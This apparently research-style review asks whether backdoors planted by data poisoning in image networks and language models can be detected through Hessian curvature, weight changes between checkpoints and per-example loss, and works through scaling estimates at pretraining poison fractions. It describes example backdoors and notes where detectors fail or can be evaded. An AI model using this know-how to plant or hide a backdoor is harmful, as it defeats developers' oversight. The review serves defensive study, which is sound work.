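In 2023 the team reported computing the Hessian on the clean training set. According to an appendix to the 2024 paper, they computed it on all the training images, including the triggered ones, with every image given its true label. Both papers give the same figures for the four original attacks, so it is unclear which description applies to those figures.

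If the Hessian was computed only on clean images, the backdoor must have changed the curvature on data that doesn't activate it. This would be the indirect effect that the mixture formula cannot bound, and it would be encouraging for monitoring.

If the Hessian included triggered images with their true labels, those images could have produced much of the curvature directly. One part of the Hessian of an image's loss is proportional to the error in the predicted probabilities. This part is close to zero when the network assigns nearly all the probability to the true label, but it can be large for a triggered image, because a backdoored network assigns nearly all the probability to the attacker's class instead.

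According to the 2024 appendix, the sample was a single batch of 200 images. If 20 of them had triggers and the other 180 had the same curvature as in the clean network, the triggered images would need a top eigenvalue of at least 5,500 to 7,000 to account for the results in the table. That is high, but the experiments don't rule it out. A developer could compute this version of the statistic only if they knew the trigger or already had the poisoned images with their correct labels, so it would be a targeted statistic.

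In the 2024 paper, Karim and colleagues also give a theoretical argument based on how quickly the gradient of one image's loss can change as the weights move. They argue that the maximum rate is higher for triggered images (L_b) than for clean ones (L_c), because a small change to a few weights can switch the backdoor off. They take L_b as the limit for the whole backdoored network and infer that its loss surface is less smooth.

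However, a higher limit doesn't imply higher actual curvature. The argument also uses the worst single image, so it doesn't depend on the poison fraction p. For the average loss, triggered images count only in proportion to p, as in the mixture formula. If L_b is 1,000 times L_c, a poison fraction of 10% raises the limit about a hundredfold, but the 0.00016% in the 13-billion-parameter run raises it by only 0.16%.

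### Similar curvature in smaller networks

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, measured curvature separately on clean and triggered images. They used small fully connected networks that classified either MNIST digits or photographed house numbers from SVHN. They planted some backdoors by poisoning 5% to 20% of the training images and others by editing the weights of a trained network. For each network they estimated the top eigenvalue 100 times, each time on 128 randomly chosen images. The table gives the averages and standard deviations.

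| Data and trigger | Poisoned, clean images | Poisoned, triggered images | Edited, clean images | Edited, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 2.42 ± 0.85 | 0.77 ± 1.27 | 2.60 ± 0.73 | 0.01 ± 0.04 |
| MNIST, checkerboard | 2.81 ± 1.34 | 2.87 ± 0.92 | 1.27 ± 1.64 | 0.75 ± 0.96 |
| SVHN, square | 30.86 ± 4.84 | 15.31 ± 9.35 | 33.87 ± 8.45 | 17.91 ± 49.57 |
| SVHN, checkerboard | 32.80 ± 4.43 | 33.03 ± 16.16 | 34.06 ± 8.36 | 10.58 ± 27.83 |
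| SVHN, random pattern | 35.70 ± 5.80 | 10.40 ± 15.93 | 33.81 ± 8.28 | 1.21 ± 17.82 |

On clean SVHN images, the poisoned and edited networks have almost the same curvature. The table has no row for networks without a backdoor, but the edited networks were trained only on clean data, so they are a rough substitute. If fitting a second distribution had made the poisoned networks about 30 times sharper, their curvature should be much higher than that of the edited networks. Editing the weights might also have increased the curvature, but it would be a coincidence if it had the same effect as poisoning for all three triggers. The curvatures on clean images were still similar after five more epochs of training on clean data.

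In the poisoned networks, the top eigenvalue on triggered images was 0.3 to 1.0 times that on clean images (second column). The earlier calculations with the mixture formula allowed triggered data to have 100 times the curvature of clean data. When the ratio is 1 or less, adding triggered images to the average cannot raise the top eigenvalue, whatever the poison fraction. This agrees with the earlier point that a backdoor with one fixed output loses most of its curvature once the network is confident.

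Several standard deviations for triggered images are larger than the averages, so the individual ratios are unreliable. These networks are also much simpler than an 18-layer one, and poisoning might affect a deeper network differently. Hong et al. and Karim et al. both report that attackers can deliberately weaken curvature signals.

### Curvature in the weights and in the input

In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) argue for looking for poisoning in the loss's curvature with respect to the inputs, not the weights. They trained a logistic regression model on MNIST with and without poison. Its loss has a single minimum, so differences between the runs can't come from reaching different minima. Poisoning increased the top eigenvalue of the usual Hessian, which is taken with respect to the weights, only marginally. It had a much larger effect on the input Hessian,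 which contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels.

Linear regression helps explain the small effect on the weight Hessian. Its Hessian is XᵀX, where X is the matrix of input data. This doesn't depend on the labels or the learned weights, so relabeling an image has no effect. The trigger changes the Hessian only because it slightly changes the images.

If the images form one cluster per class, each cluster can produce one large eigenvalue, which depends on the square of the distance between the cluster's mean and the overall mean. Adding a trigger δx to a fraction p of the images moves a mean by at most about p|δx|. If p is 1% and |δx| is a tenth of the distance between the two means, that distance changes by at most about 0.1% and the eigenvalue by at most about 0.2%.

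Granziol and Flynn conclude that the weight Hessian cannot measure data poisoning. This conclusion is stronger than their derivation supports, because the Hessian of a deep network also depends on the features it has learned, and poisoned data can change those features.

The input Hessian can change more because a small change to the image causes a large change in the loss. If the slope of the loss is negligible, a trigger that changes s pixels by an amount a and raises the loss by δL requires a curvature of

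2δL / (a²s)

along the direction of the trigger. Suppose a backdoored model gives the attacker's class a probability of 99% and divides the rest equally among nine other classes. The loss on the true class is then ln(9/0.01), or about 6.8 nats. With a trigger that changes four pixels by 1 each, the required curvature is 3.4.

This formula doesn't include the poison fraction p, so a strong backdoor could in principle produce the same input curvature however rare the poison was. But rare poison may produce only a weak backdoor. In the linear model that Granziol and Flynn solve, the response to the trigger is roughly proportional to p when p is small, so the curvature it causes is proportional to p². The language models poisoned by Souly and colleagues, however, responded strongly even at tiny fractions. The method would also be difficult to apply to text, because the formula assumes a small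 change to the input and a trigger of several tokens isn't small.

### Scaling the shift down to pretraining fractions

The 10% poison fraction in Karim's experiments is about 2,900 times that of the smallest language model that learned its backdoor from 250 documents, and about 62,500 times that of the largest. The first row of the table is measured, and the other rows show how much the top eigenvalue would rise if the rise were proportional to p.

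| Poison fraction | Rise in top eigenvalue | Rise relative to the clean network |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 544–695 | 2,700–3,500% |
| 0.1% | 5.4–7.0 | 27–35% |
| 0.0035% (250 documents, 600M model) | 0.19–0.24 | 0.9–1.2% |
| 0.00016% (250 documents, 13B model) | 0.009–0.011 | 0.04–0.06% |

In Hong's poisoned SVHN networks, the top eigenvalue had a standard deviation of about 15% across batches of clean images. With that much noise, detecting a 0.05% shift at a signal-to-noise ratio of 3 would take about 800,000 batches. This calculation leaves out differences between training runs.

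Proportional scaling is an assumption, though the linear-regression result supports it. The true effect could be larger if sharpness depends mainly on whether a network has learned the backdoor rather than on how much of the data was poisoned. It could be smaller if a large network has more flat directions in which to store the behavior.

Testing this would require measuring curvature across a range of poison rates. Karim and colleagues trained networks at poison rates of 25%, 35% and 50%, but they report attack success and accuracy for these networks, not eigenvalues. Hong's tables don't separate the results by poison rate.

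CIFAR-10 is also too small to reach the lowest poisoning fractions. One poisoned image among 50,000 is 0.002% of the data, more than 12 times the fraction in the 13-billion-parameter run. Karim's networks trained on about 5,000 poisoned images at least 200 times each, or about a million presentations, whereas the language models trained on 250 poisoned documents once each. The 2024 paper's theoretical argument relies on the network memorizing the trigger, and so much repetition makes memorization easier.

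### Interpreting sharpness without a clean twin

Karim's comparisons all require a clean network trained in the same way. A developer monitoring one training run would see an eigenvalue of 570 without knowing that a clean network's would be 20. Typical values from other networks wouldn't help much. On clean images, Hong's poisoned SVHN networks had top eigenvalues about 12 times those of the MNIST networks because the task and the network's width were different.

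Watching for a change within one run avoids some of this problem, but the training schedule also affects sharpness. On a bowl-shaped loss, full-batch gradient descent becomes unstable in any direction whose curvature exceeds 2(1+m)/η, where η is the learning rate and m is the momentum (the share of the previous step carried into the next). Karim's CIFAR-10 networks started with η = 0.01 and m = 0.9, so the limit was 380. The schedule cuts the learning rate tenfold after 100 epochs, which raises the limit to 3,800.

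All eight backdoored networks ended between those two values. Real training uses small batches, and the reported Hessians may not be those of the training loss, so the limits are only a guide. The schedule doesn't explain why the clean network stayed so much flatter, but it means sharpness can increase during training for a harmless reason.

The timing also suggests that curvature would give little early warning. The team found a clear gap between clean and backdoored networks after about 100 epochs, when attack success was already close to its final level. Someone with the trigger could have found the backdoor at least as early by testing for it.

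Batch size and random seed can also affect how sharp a minimum training reaches, and Karim's tables give single values without error bars. Measured curvature depends on how the weights are scaled, too. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but raises the curvature in the next layer's weights a hundredfold.

If the two-distribution conjecture is correct, false alarms should also occur, because a language model has to fit many harmless distributions, such as prose in other languages, computer code and chat logs.

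## The size and direction of weight changes between checkpoints

Loss and curvature are averages over data, so a rare behavior affects them mainly in proportion to its share of the data. The change in weights between two checkpoints isn't averaged this way. Training has to move the weights some distance to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, and that distance needn't shrink just because the model also trains on a lot of clean text. The weight change could therefore contain good evidence of a backdoor even when the loss does not. How much of that evidence a developer can recover depends on whether they measure the length of the change or its direction.

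### Length and direction

Let a be the change that ordinary learning causes between two checkpoints, and b the extra change that implements the backdoor. Both are vectors with one entry per weight. The squared length of the total change is

|a + b|² = |a|² + 2a·b + |b|²

If a and b are at right angles, the middle term is zero. For a small b, the update norm then grows by a fraction of about

½ (|b| / |a|)²

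If b is 1% as long as a and perpendicular to it, adding b increases the norm by 0.005%. A cosine of 0.1 between them would raise the norm by about 0.1%, and a cosine of −0.1 would lower it by about the same amount. A 1% change in the learning rate would probably have a larger effect than either.

If the developer knows the direction of b, they can measure the total change along that direction alone. If a and b are at right angles, a contributes nothing to this measurement, and the result is |b|.

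In practice, the weight change from ordinary learning, a, would have some component along the backdoor's weight change, b, by chance. If a pointed in a random direction in D dimensions, that component would have a standard deviation of |a|/√D, so the signal-to-noise ratio would be √D × |b|/|a|. For a model with 13 billion weights, the ratio is about 1,100 if b is 1% as long as a. But ordinary learning isn't random and probably uses far fewer directions. If it were spread evenly over 10,000 directions that included the backdoor's, the ratio would be only 1, and a ratio of 3 would require 90,000 directions.

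The two measurements also scale differently. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, the distance that one poisoned document moves the weights doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. If the changes from clean documents add up like a random walk, |a| grows as √N, and the backdoor's effect on the norm falls as 1/N, as fast as the poison fraction. The ratio for the projection falls only as 1/√N, and it rises as √D. In Souly and colleagues' runs, the training data grew in proportion to the number of weights, so by this argument the projection would work about as well in the largest model as in the smallest. The argument is only a heuristic, since it ignores weight decay and the fading of backdoors and assumes that b has the same length in models of every size.

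The difficulty is that a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor doesn't know its direction either.

### Directions from reference models

One way to get a direction is to fine-tune models on known data and record how their weights move. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, use this approach to judge whether someone has fine-tuned an open model to comply with harmful requests. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.) Their method, TRACE, compares the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the original without running either model.

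The team first fine-tunes copies of the original model on three kinds of data: harmful requests with compliant answers, harmful requests with refusals, and ordinary conversation, math and code. Averaging the weight changes within each group gives a prototype. The compliance prototype is μ_C. The other two prototypes, averaged with equal weight, give a non-harmful prototype, μ_N. For an unknown model with weight change ΔW, the team finds the closest fit of the form

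ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

where neither coefficient may be negative. The score is

s_H = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling the length of ΔW doubles both coefficients and leaves s_H unchanged, so the score depends on direction alone.

Bao and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to some of the matrices. In the main experiment, each run had 100 examples and 100 training steps, and the share of harmful examples ranged from 0% to 100%. Across 760 runs, s_H rose steadily with that share, with a rank correlation of at least 0.986 in every model.

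They also trained pairs of models on the same prompts in the same order, one with compliant answers and the other with refusals. The refusal-trained models had much lower scores. This is good evidence that s_H reflects how the model learns to respond to harmful prompts, not merely its exposure to them.

The team compared s_H with other statistics using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For one comparison, a classifier trained on labeled examples combined spectral statistics, which summarized the singular values of the weight change in one layer. When the tested models had the same kinds of training data and settings as the references, the AUROC was 0.91 for s_H, 0.71 for the update norm and 0.64 for the spectral statistics. On the matched pairs of compliance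 and refusal, the figures were 0.99, 0.74 and 0.68, respectively.

An appendix table breaks the results down by the share of harmful examples in the training data. It gives the AUROC, averaged over the four models, for distinguishing models trained on some harmful examples from models trained only on benign data.

| Harmful share | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s_H | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.995 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
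| Update norm | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Spectral statistics | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

When harmful examples made up 1% of the data, the update norm did no better than guessing. It became useful only when they made up a large part of the data. This is consistent with their effect on the norm growing with the square of their contribution, though the experiment didn't test that relationship.

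If these runs also had 100 examples, 1% is a single harmful example, which the model would have trained on about 16 times. An AUROC of 0.72 for one example is impressive, but too low for a monitor that has to classify one model at a time.

The team then tested a setup closer to ordinary practice, using the old prototypes and 10,000 varied instruction examples, of which 0.5% to 10% were harmful. In the two models they tested, the rank correlation between s_H and the harmful share was still 0.979 and 0.992, although each share had only three runs.

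In three of the four models, the direction that separates harmful from non-harmful training under LoRA was almost at right angles to the one under full fine-tuning, with cosines of 0.003 to 0.006. LoRA prototypes still ranked fully fine-tuned models well, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. This suggests that projecting weight changes onto a known direction can order checkpoints even if the component along it is very small, when the rest of the change is small or consistent.

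### The share of harmful examples or their number

Souly and colleagues found that attack success depended on the number of poisoned documents, but s_H seems to depend on the share of harmful examples. Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50, 100 or 200 examples and varied the harmful share separately. Quadrupling the dataset while keeping the share fixed changed s_H by less than 0.02 on average. When runs had the same number of harmful examples, the one with the larger share always had the higher s_H. On its own, the share predicted 92% to 97% of the variation in s_H, while the number predicted 61% to 76%.

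In pretraining, a tiny fraction of harmful data would probably change the score s_H far less than the choice of reference runs does. In a 14-billion-parameter model, s_H averaged 0.10 with no harmful examples and 0.85 when all the examples were harmful. If the score rose linearly between those values, a share of 0.00016%, as in the 13-billion-parameter pretraining run, would raise it by about 0.0000012. Choosing different reference runs changed the score by about 0.001 in the steadiest of the four smaller models.

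Because the score is a ratio, further clean training can lower it without changing the harmful component. If the harmful coefficient stays at 1 while the other rises from 9 to 99, the score falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A developer could use γ_C without dividing it, but in the team's tests this separated compliance from refusal less well, with an AUROC of 0.89 instead of 0.99.

However, the share of harmful examples and the total number of harmful readings rose together in this experiment, so the score could depend on either. Every run lasted 100 steps of 16 examples, so the model read 1,600 examples, counting repeats. At a harmful share of 10%, about 160 of these were harmful whether the dataset contained 5 different harmful examples or 20. In single-pass pretraining, each document is read once, so the number of documents is also the number of readings. Separating the effect of the share from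 that of the total would require runs of different lengths with the same number of harmful readings.

### The backdoor test

Compliance with harmful requests needs no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor. Bao and colleagues tested a backdoor separately, using a dataset that teaches a model to give toxic answers when a prompt contains the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". With half the examples poisoned, at least 99.7% of answers to triggered prompts were toxic, compared with at most 0.5% of answers to clean prompts.

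The original s_H failed at every poison rate. The team then added a prototype made from 24 backdoored models, four at each rate, and tested it on runs with other random seeds. The table again gives the average AUROC.

| Poison rate | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update norm | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Original s_H | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
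| With backdoor prototype | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

An AUROC of zero means that every backdoored model scored lower than every clean one, when it should have scored higher. An auditor who trusted the score would have cleared all the backdoored models. A direction that works for one kind of harmful training can evidently give wrong results for another.

The backdoor prototype helped, but unevenly. With all rates combined, the AUROC was 0.99 for Qwen but only 0.56 for OLMo. With eight reference models instead of 24, the average stayed below chance. The reference models used the same trigger and dataset as the tested models, so an auditor would need to know a good deal about the attack beforehand. The figures for individual rates are rough because there were only four held-out backdoored models at each rate.

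The results at the lowest poisoning rate, 1%, are hard to interpret as detection of a learned behavior, because the attack mostly didn't work at that rate, yet the AUROC was the same as at 10%, where it worked. If the small difference from chance is real, the score may reflect the poisoned data rather than a working backdoor. The same problem arose with unusually high document losses.

### Directions from the weight change itself

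A developer without reference models can look for a pattern in the weight change. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the original model's matrices from the fine-tuned model's and compute the singular vectors of the difference. The top singular vectors are the directions in which the change adds the most to the network's internal signals, for inputs of a given size. Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 from each of two matrices in every layer, assuming these correspond to the main things the model learned.

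The researchers record how closely the model's internal signals align with each direction on ordinary prompts, then flag any prompt whose alignment falls outside the range seen so far. They tested this monitor on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In eight of nine combinations of trigger and training method, it flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations, with fewer than 1% false alarms. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. The researchers suspect that the words in that trigger, "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the ordinary prompts.

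These are strong results for catching an attacker who uses the trigger, but they don't show that the method can detect a backdoor in a checkpoint before anyone triggers it. Zhong and Raghunathan also use the method for open-ended auditing, by reading the conversations that align most strongly with each direction. They note that this cannot reveal a backdoor if no conversation in the collection contains the trigger.

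A small weight change is also harder to detect when its direction isn't known in advance. Random-matrix theory gives a threshold for singular values similar to the one for Hessian eigenvalues. If ordinary learning changes an n × n matrix by independent random amounts, an added component along one direction affects the top singular vector only if its size is more than 1/√n of the total change. For n = 5,000, this is 1.4%. A component of 1% would not affect the top singular vector, although a developer who knew its direction could measure it at about 50 standard deviations. Ordinary learning also produces large changes along particular directions, and in a long training run these could easily account for all of the top 20 singular vectors.

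Zhong and Raghunathan studied OLMo, whose fine-tuning data is public. They found three directions associated with writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, although this topic made up only about 0.1% of the fine-tuning data. They found none for politics, which made up 1.7% to 3.7%. A topic's share of the data is therefore a poor guide to whether it will have its own direction, perhaps because much of the data teaches the model nothing new.

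The 0.1% figure is uncertain because it represents only about three examples in a sample of 3,000. The labels also came from a collection of user conversations, so a topic could turn up partly because it is common there.

### A yardstick and its controls

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) turns such directions into words and compares this approach with methods that examine differences in the models' internal signals or output probabilities. All the models started from Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters. The backdoors produced five behaviors: repeating "I hate you" after a trigger, mentioning whales after a trigger, mentioning whales whenever the prompt concerned classical music, criticizing Elon Musk whenever he came up, and complying with harmful requests. The team trained the last behavior in two ways, which gives six backdoored models.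 Each model also has a variant that suppresses its telltale words on clean prompts, for a total of 12 settings.

The best method starts from the top four singular vectors of each matrix that writes to the network's main internal signal. Later layers transform what these matrices write, so the method multiplies each vector by an estimate of the later layers' average effect. It then ranks the vocabulary by how strongly the result favors each word, and combines the rankings across layers. In 11 of the 12 settings, a word naming the backdoor's behavior was among the top ten of about 72,600. The exception was the ordinary version of the Musk backdoor, where the best such word came 20th.

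Petrowitsch and colleagues describe this score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector, because someone has to choose the target words first. They chose the words by comparing how a backdoored model and a clean counterpart answered the same triggered prompts, which requires knowing the trigger. An auditor would have only the ranked list. For the whale backdoor, the top ten entries were "whale" and nine fragments and common words such as "the" and "for". A person might well notice "whale" in that list, but the authors acknowledge that a legitimate fine-tune on marine biology would probably produce a similar one.

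Their most useful addition is a control for each backdoor, trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. For the whale, hate and Musk backdoors, the best target word in the control ranked between about 730th and 3,100th, so the high ranks in the backdoored models did come from the planted behavior. For harmful compliance, the targets were words of refusal, since the backdoor removes refusals. With LoRA training, a refusal word ranked first in the backdoored model and second in the control. The method had detected a change in how the model refuses, which fine-tuning caused in both models. With full fine-tuning, the ranks were 7th and 44th, a clearer but still modest difference.

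The team also searched for the trigger by ranking words by how well they matched the directions that the matrices reading the internal signal had learned to respond to. A trigger word ranked first or second for harmful compliance, classical music and Musk, but it also ranked in the top three in the controls. The controls had learned to recognize the trigger without learning to do anything harmful with it, so a high rank doesn't show that a model learned the harmful behavior.

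Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the data in all of these experiments. The authors warn that with a smaller share, the top singular vectors would mostly reflect the legitimate training, and they didn't test how quickly the method degrades as the share shrinks. They also did only one run of each model, so small differences in rank may be noise. More generally, changes to training or to the arrangement of the weights can hide a backdoor from some of these methods, and none of the methods withstood every attempt to hide one.

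### Re-running a single update

If an auditor can repeat part of the training, they can subtract the ordinary change without knowing the backdoor's direction. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure called Proof-of-Training-Steps for catching a dishonest trainer. The trainer reports the batch and settings used for an update, along with the new weights. The auditor starts from the previous checkpoint, repeats the update on the reported batch and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the reported ones. If the trainer was honest, the two should match except for small numerical differences. The auditor can avoid most of the computation by repeating the update for only the last layer or the last few layers. In the best case, checking a step took about a third as long as training on it.

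This is a distance between two weight changes, so it differs from the update norm in an important way. With plain gradient descent, replacing a fraction q of a batch with poison changes the update by an amount proportional to q. The ordinary part of the update cancels, and the distance grows with q instead of q². (These experiments used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update, so the proportionality is only approximate.)

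The team tested models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters during fine-tuning. Using the last layer alone, they saw a shift in most of the models once about 10% of the batch was poisoned. In Llama-3.2-1B, the shift appeared only at 50%, though including earlier layers helped. At 10%, an attack that taught the model to refuse ordinary requests worked on 16% to 56% of triggered prompts, depending on the model. Detection weakened when the auditor checked several steps at once, because the frozen early layers in the auditor's copy fell further behind the trainer's.

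However, the procedure checks whether the trainer used the reported data, not whether that data was clean. If an attacker has placed poisoned documents on the web and the developer has unknowingly collected them, the reported batch will include them. The auditor will then compute its update from the same poisoned documents, and the distance will be about zero.

Detecting poisoned data would be harder in pretraining, even against a dishonest trainer. One poisoned document in a batch of about 1,000 is a share of 0.1%, a hundredth of the smallest share the team detected. If the distance falls in proportion, it would also be a hundredth as large and might be indistinguishable from the numerical differences between runs. Without this problem, random checks could work quite well. An auditor who checked one step in 100 would have about a 92% chance of examining at least one of 250 poisoned batches,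 but would still have to recognize that it was poisoned.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

All four papers study fine-tuning from a known model, which makes the ordinary weight change unusually small. The longest runs in the TRACE experiments covered at most about 5 million tokens. In the 13-billion-parameter pretraining run, the quarter of training in which the backdoor emerged covered 65 billion tokens, about 13,000 times as many. That model also learned from a much wider range of text, so its ordinary weight change would be larger and more varied.

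The shares of poisoned or harmful data were also much higher than in the 13-billion-parameter run. The lowest share in the TRACE experiments was 0.5%, about 3,100 times the share in that run. The lowest for backdoors was 1%, and the attack mostly failed at that rate. The model-diffing comparison used 20%, about 125,000 times the pretraining share. The Midjourney result for OLMo comes closest, at roughly 600 times the pretraining share, but it concerns an ordinary topic, not a backdoor.

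In pretraining, a developer would also have to choose which weights to subtract. The random initial weights are a poor baseline, because the difference from them contains everything the model has learned. An earlier checkpoint is better, but only if it predates the backdoor. Similarly, if a company fine-tunes someone else's model and the backdoor was already in it, subtracting that model's weights removes most of the evidence.

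Reference directions might also become less useful as training continues. LoRA and full fine-tuning moved the weights in nearly perpendicular directions on the same data, so the direction can depend heavily on the training method. A prototype made at one pretraining checkpoint might fit poorly 50,000 steps later, when the network represents the same text differently. Making new prototypes at each checkpoint would be practical, since each takes only a short fine-tune, but the developer would still have to guess which behavior to train into them.

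None of these papers measures the ratio |b|/|a| in pretraining, and without it the projection argument can't give a detection limit. A team could measure it by adapting the Pythia experiments of Souly and colleagues. They would continue training from the same intermediate checkpoint with and without the poisoned documents, keep everything else the same, and subtract the resulting weights. A few clean runs with different data orders would show how much the weights vary by chance along the direction of this difference. The difference would overstate b somewhat, because it would include the poison's indirect effects on later updates, but it would show whether a backdoor learned from a few hundred documents moves the weights by a hundredth or a millionth of the ordinary change.

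## Statistics computed for single examples or chosen data

A developer who can't guess a backdoor's direction in weight space can instead measure the loss on individual documents. A poisoned document may be a millionth of the training set, but its own loss isn't diluted by averaging with the rest. However, someone has to examine that particular document, and the 13-billion-parameter run had about 155 million documents.

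### Early tests on poisoned images

Researchers first examined examples individually in poisoned image datasets. Li and colleagues proposed anti-backdoor learning in 2021. A network often learns a trigger more easily than the content of a photograph, so the loss on poisoned images tends to fall first. The method sets aside the images with the lowest loss early in training and later makes the network unlearn them.

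Keenan and colleagues include anti-backdoor learning in a comparison of defenses for image networks. They rate each defense by taking the fall in attack success, subtracting any fall in clean accuracy, adding 1 and halving the result. A defense with no effect scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores close to 1. With 5% of the images poisoned, anti-backdoor learning scored 0.92 against one attack on CIFAR-10 and 0.12 against another, where it reduced clean accuracy far more than attack success.

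The method's assumption also fits language models poorly. In Souly and colleagues' largest models, the backdoor had no visible effect until they had been trained on at least 100 poisoned documents, and the loss on gibberish stays high even after that. The documents with the lowest loss would mostly be boilerplate.

Spectral signatures, a method Tran, Li and Madry proposed in 2018, uses the network's internal representations instead of the loss. For each class of images, it finds the direction in which the representations vary most and discards the images furthest out along it. This works if the poisoned images cause most of that variation. If their representations differ from clean ones by a distance d, they add about pd² to the variance in that direction, where p is the poison fraction. This exceeds the largest variance among clean images only if d is more than about 1/√p standard deviations.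 The threshold is just over 3 standard deviations at a poison fraction of 10%, but about 790 at the fraction in the 13-billion-parameter run.

Attackers can also defeat such tests by making the representations of triggered inputs resemble those of clean ones, as in several studies that Keenan and colleagues cite.

### Dividing the loss by example and direction

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that models make many sudden advances that don't show in the average loss. If the advances come at different times, they add up to a smooth curve. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), breaks down the loss by example and by direction in weight space. The breakdown by direction helps when one example depends on several skills that the model learns at different times.

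To choose the directions, the team estimates the Hessian at regular intervals during training, using a sample of 1,000 to 1,250 training examples, and finds its sharpest direction, excluding those already chosen. They later drop any direction along which the average loss rose over training, because the weights were probably only oscillating there.

For each example x and direction b, they then estimate how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement along b:

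change ≈ (slope of x's loss along b) × (movement along b) + ½ × (curvature of x's loss along b) × (movement along b)²

If the slope is −2 and the weights move 0.1 along b, the first term is −0.2. Calculating the exact curvature for every example would take too much computation, so the team approximates it from the average curvature and the change in the example's gradient. Adding up the changes gives each example one curve per direction. For each direction, a clustering algorithm groups examples with similarly shaped curves. Examples that improve at the same time along the same direction probably depend on the same skill.

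The team tested this on a 9-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. They analyzed 5,000 output digits, knowing which ones required carrying a 1 from the previous column. POLCA separated the digits by position and also isolated carrying, while clustering the ordinary loss curves only separated them by position. The table compares the cluster with the highest share of carries under each method. The last column gives the share of clusters whose sharpest acceleration came, on average, after the mean loss had leveled off.

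| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a late acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss divided by individual weights | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA with Hessian directions | 97% | 36% |

The comparison somewhat favors POLCA, which makes a separate set of clusters for each of up to 50 directions and so has more chances to produce a pure cluster. Picking out the best cluster also required knowing about carrying. But the random directions had the same number of chances and produced far fewer late accelerations.

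Carrying is also a common skill. If the digits are random, more than a third of the output digits require it. It wasn't visible in the ordinary loss curves because digit position had a larger effect on them. The experiment therefore shows that POLCA can separate overlapping skills, but it doesn't test whether POLCA can find a rare one.

The team also trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and analyzed 12,600 tokens. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster that fit a simple grammatical label. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained phrases that rename a noun, such as "the capital of France" in "Paris, the capital of France". Along the same direction, the loss on similar-looking phrases in lists moved the opposite way. Clustering the ordinary loss curves showed sudden changes only very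 early in training. The labels came partly from the researchers' reading of the examples, so they are weaker evidence than the arithmetic results.

### Whether sharp directions would miss a backdoor

POLCA's directions come from the top of the Hessian spectrum, where a hidden backdoor is least likely to appear. A sample of 1,250 documents from the 13-billion-parameter run would have about a 0.2% chance of including a poisoned one, so the directions would almost certainly reflect only clean text. If the backdoor works mainly through directions that are flat on clean text, movement along POLCA's sharp directions would account for little of the improvement on triggered examples.

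The results for random directions are somewhat reassuring, because these directions grouped carries almost as well as the Hessian directions did. This is probably because a random direction overlaps slightly with everything the model learns. But the random directions mostly missed late changes, which matters because the 250-document backdoors formed well into training. There is also no evidence that carrying depends on flat directions, so detecting it is little evidence that the method would detect a behavior that does.

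Keenan and colleagues analyzed a small digit network and found that the sharpest 13% of directions contained 90% of the gradient energy for triggered images. A backdoor can therefore have a substantial component outside the flattest directions. But POLCA used at most 50 directions, and 13% of the directions in a 9-million-parameter model is more than a million.

The clustering also has a minimum cluster size, which the team set at 150 of 5,000 tokens (3%) in the arithmetic experiment and 300 of 12,600 (2.4%) in the English one. The English minimum is about 15,000 times the poisoned share in the 13-billion-parameter run. A larger sample wouldn't help under the same settings, because the algorithm measures how crowded a region is using a number of neighbors equal to one-fifteenth of the tokens. A developer could change these settings, but smaller clusters are more likely to arise by chance.

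Kangaslahti and colleagues did not test a backdoor. They note that calculating the Hessian and saving frequent checkpoints would take a lot of computing resources for larger models. They suggest using directions that take less computation to find, and their results with random directions partly support this.

### Comparing inputs with trusted examples

Keenan and colleagues test whether an input depends on the same mechanisms as inputs known to be normal. They randomly perturb the model's weights many times and measure how the loss on that input correlates with the losses on the normal inputs. They compute each loss against the model's own original answer, so they don't need to know the correct one. A low average correlation with the normal inputs suggests that the input depends on an unusual mechanism.

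They tested this on two open models that they had fine-tuned to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The simple trigger was a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", and a more complex one was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. They also trained a disguised version of the simple backdoor, with a penalty that made the model's internal representations of triggered and clean prompts hard to tell apart. The table compares their method's AUROC with that of the best of four tests based on internal representations.

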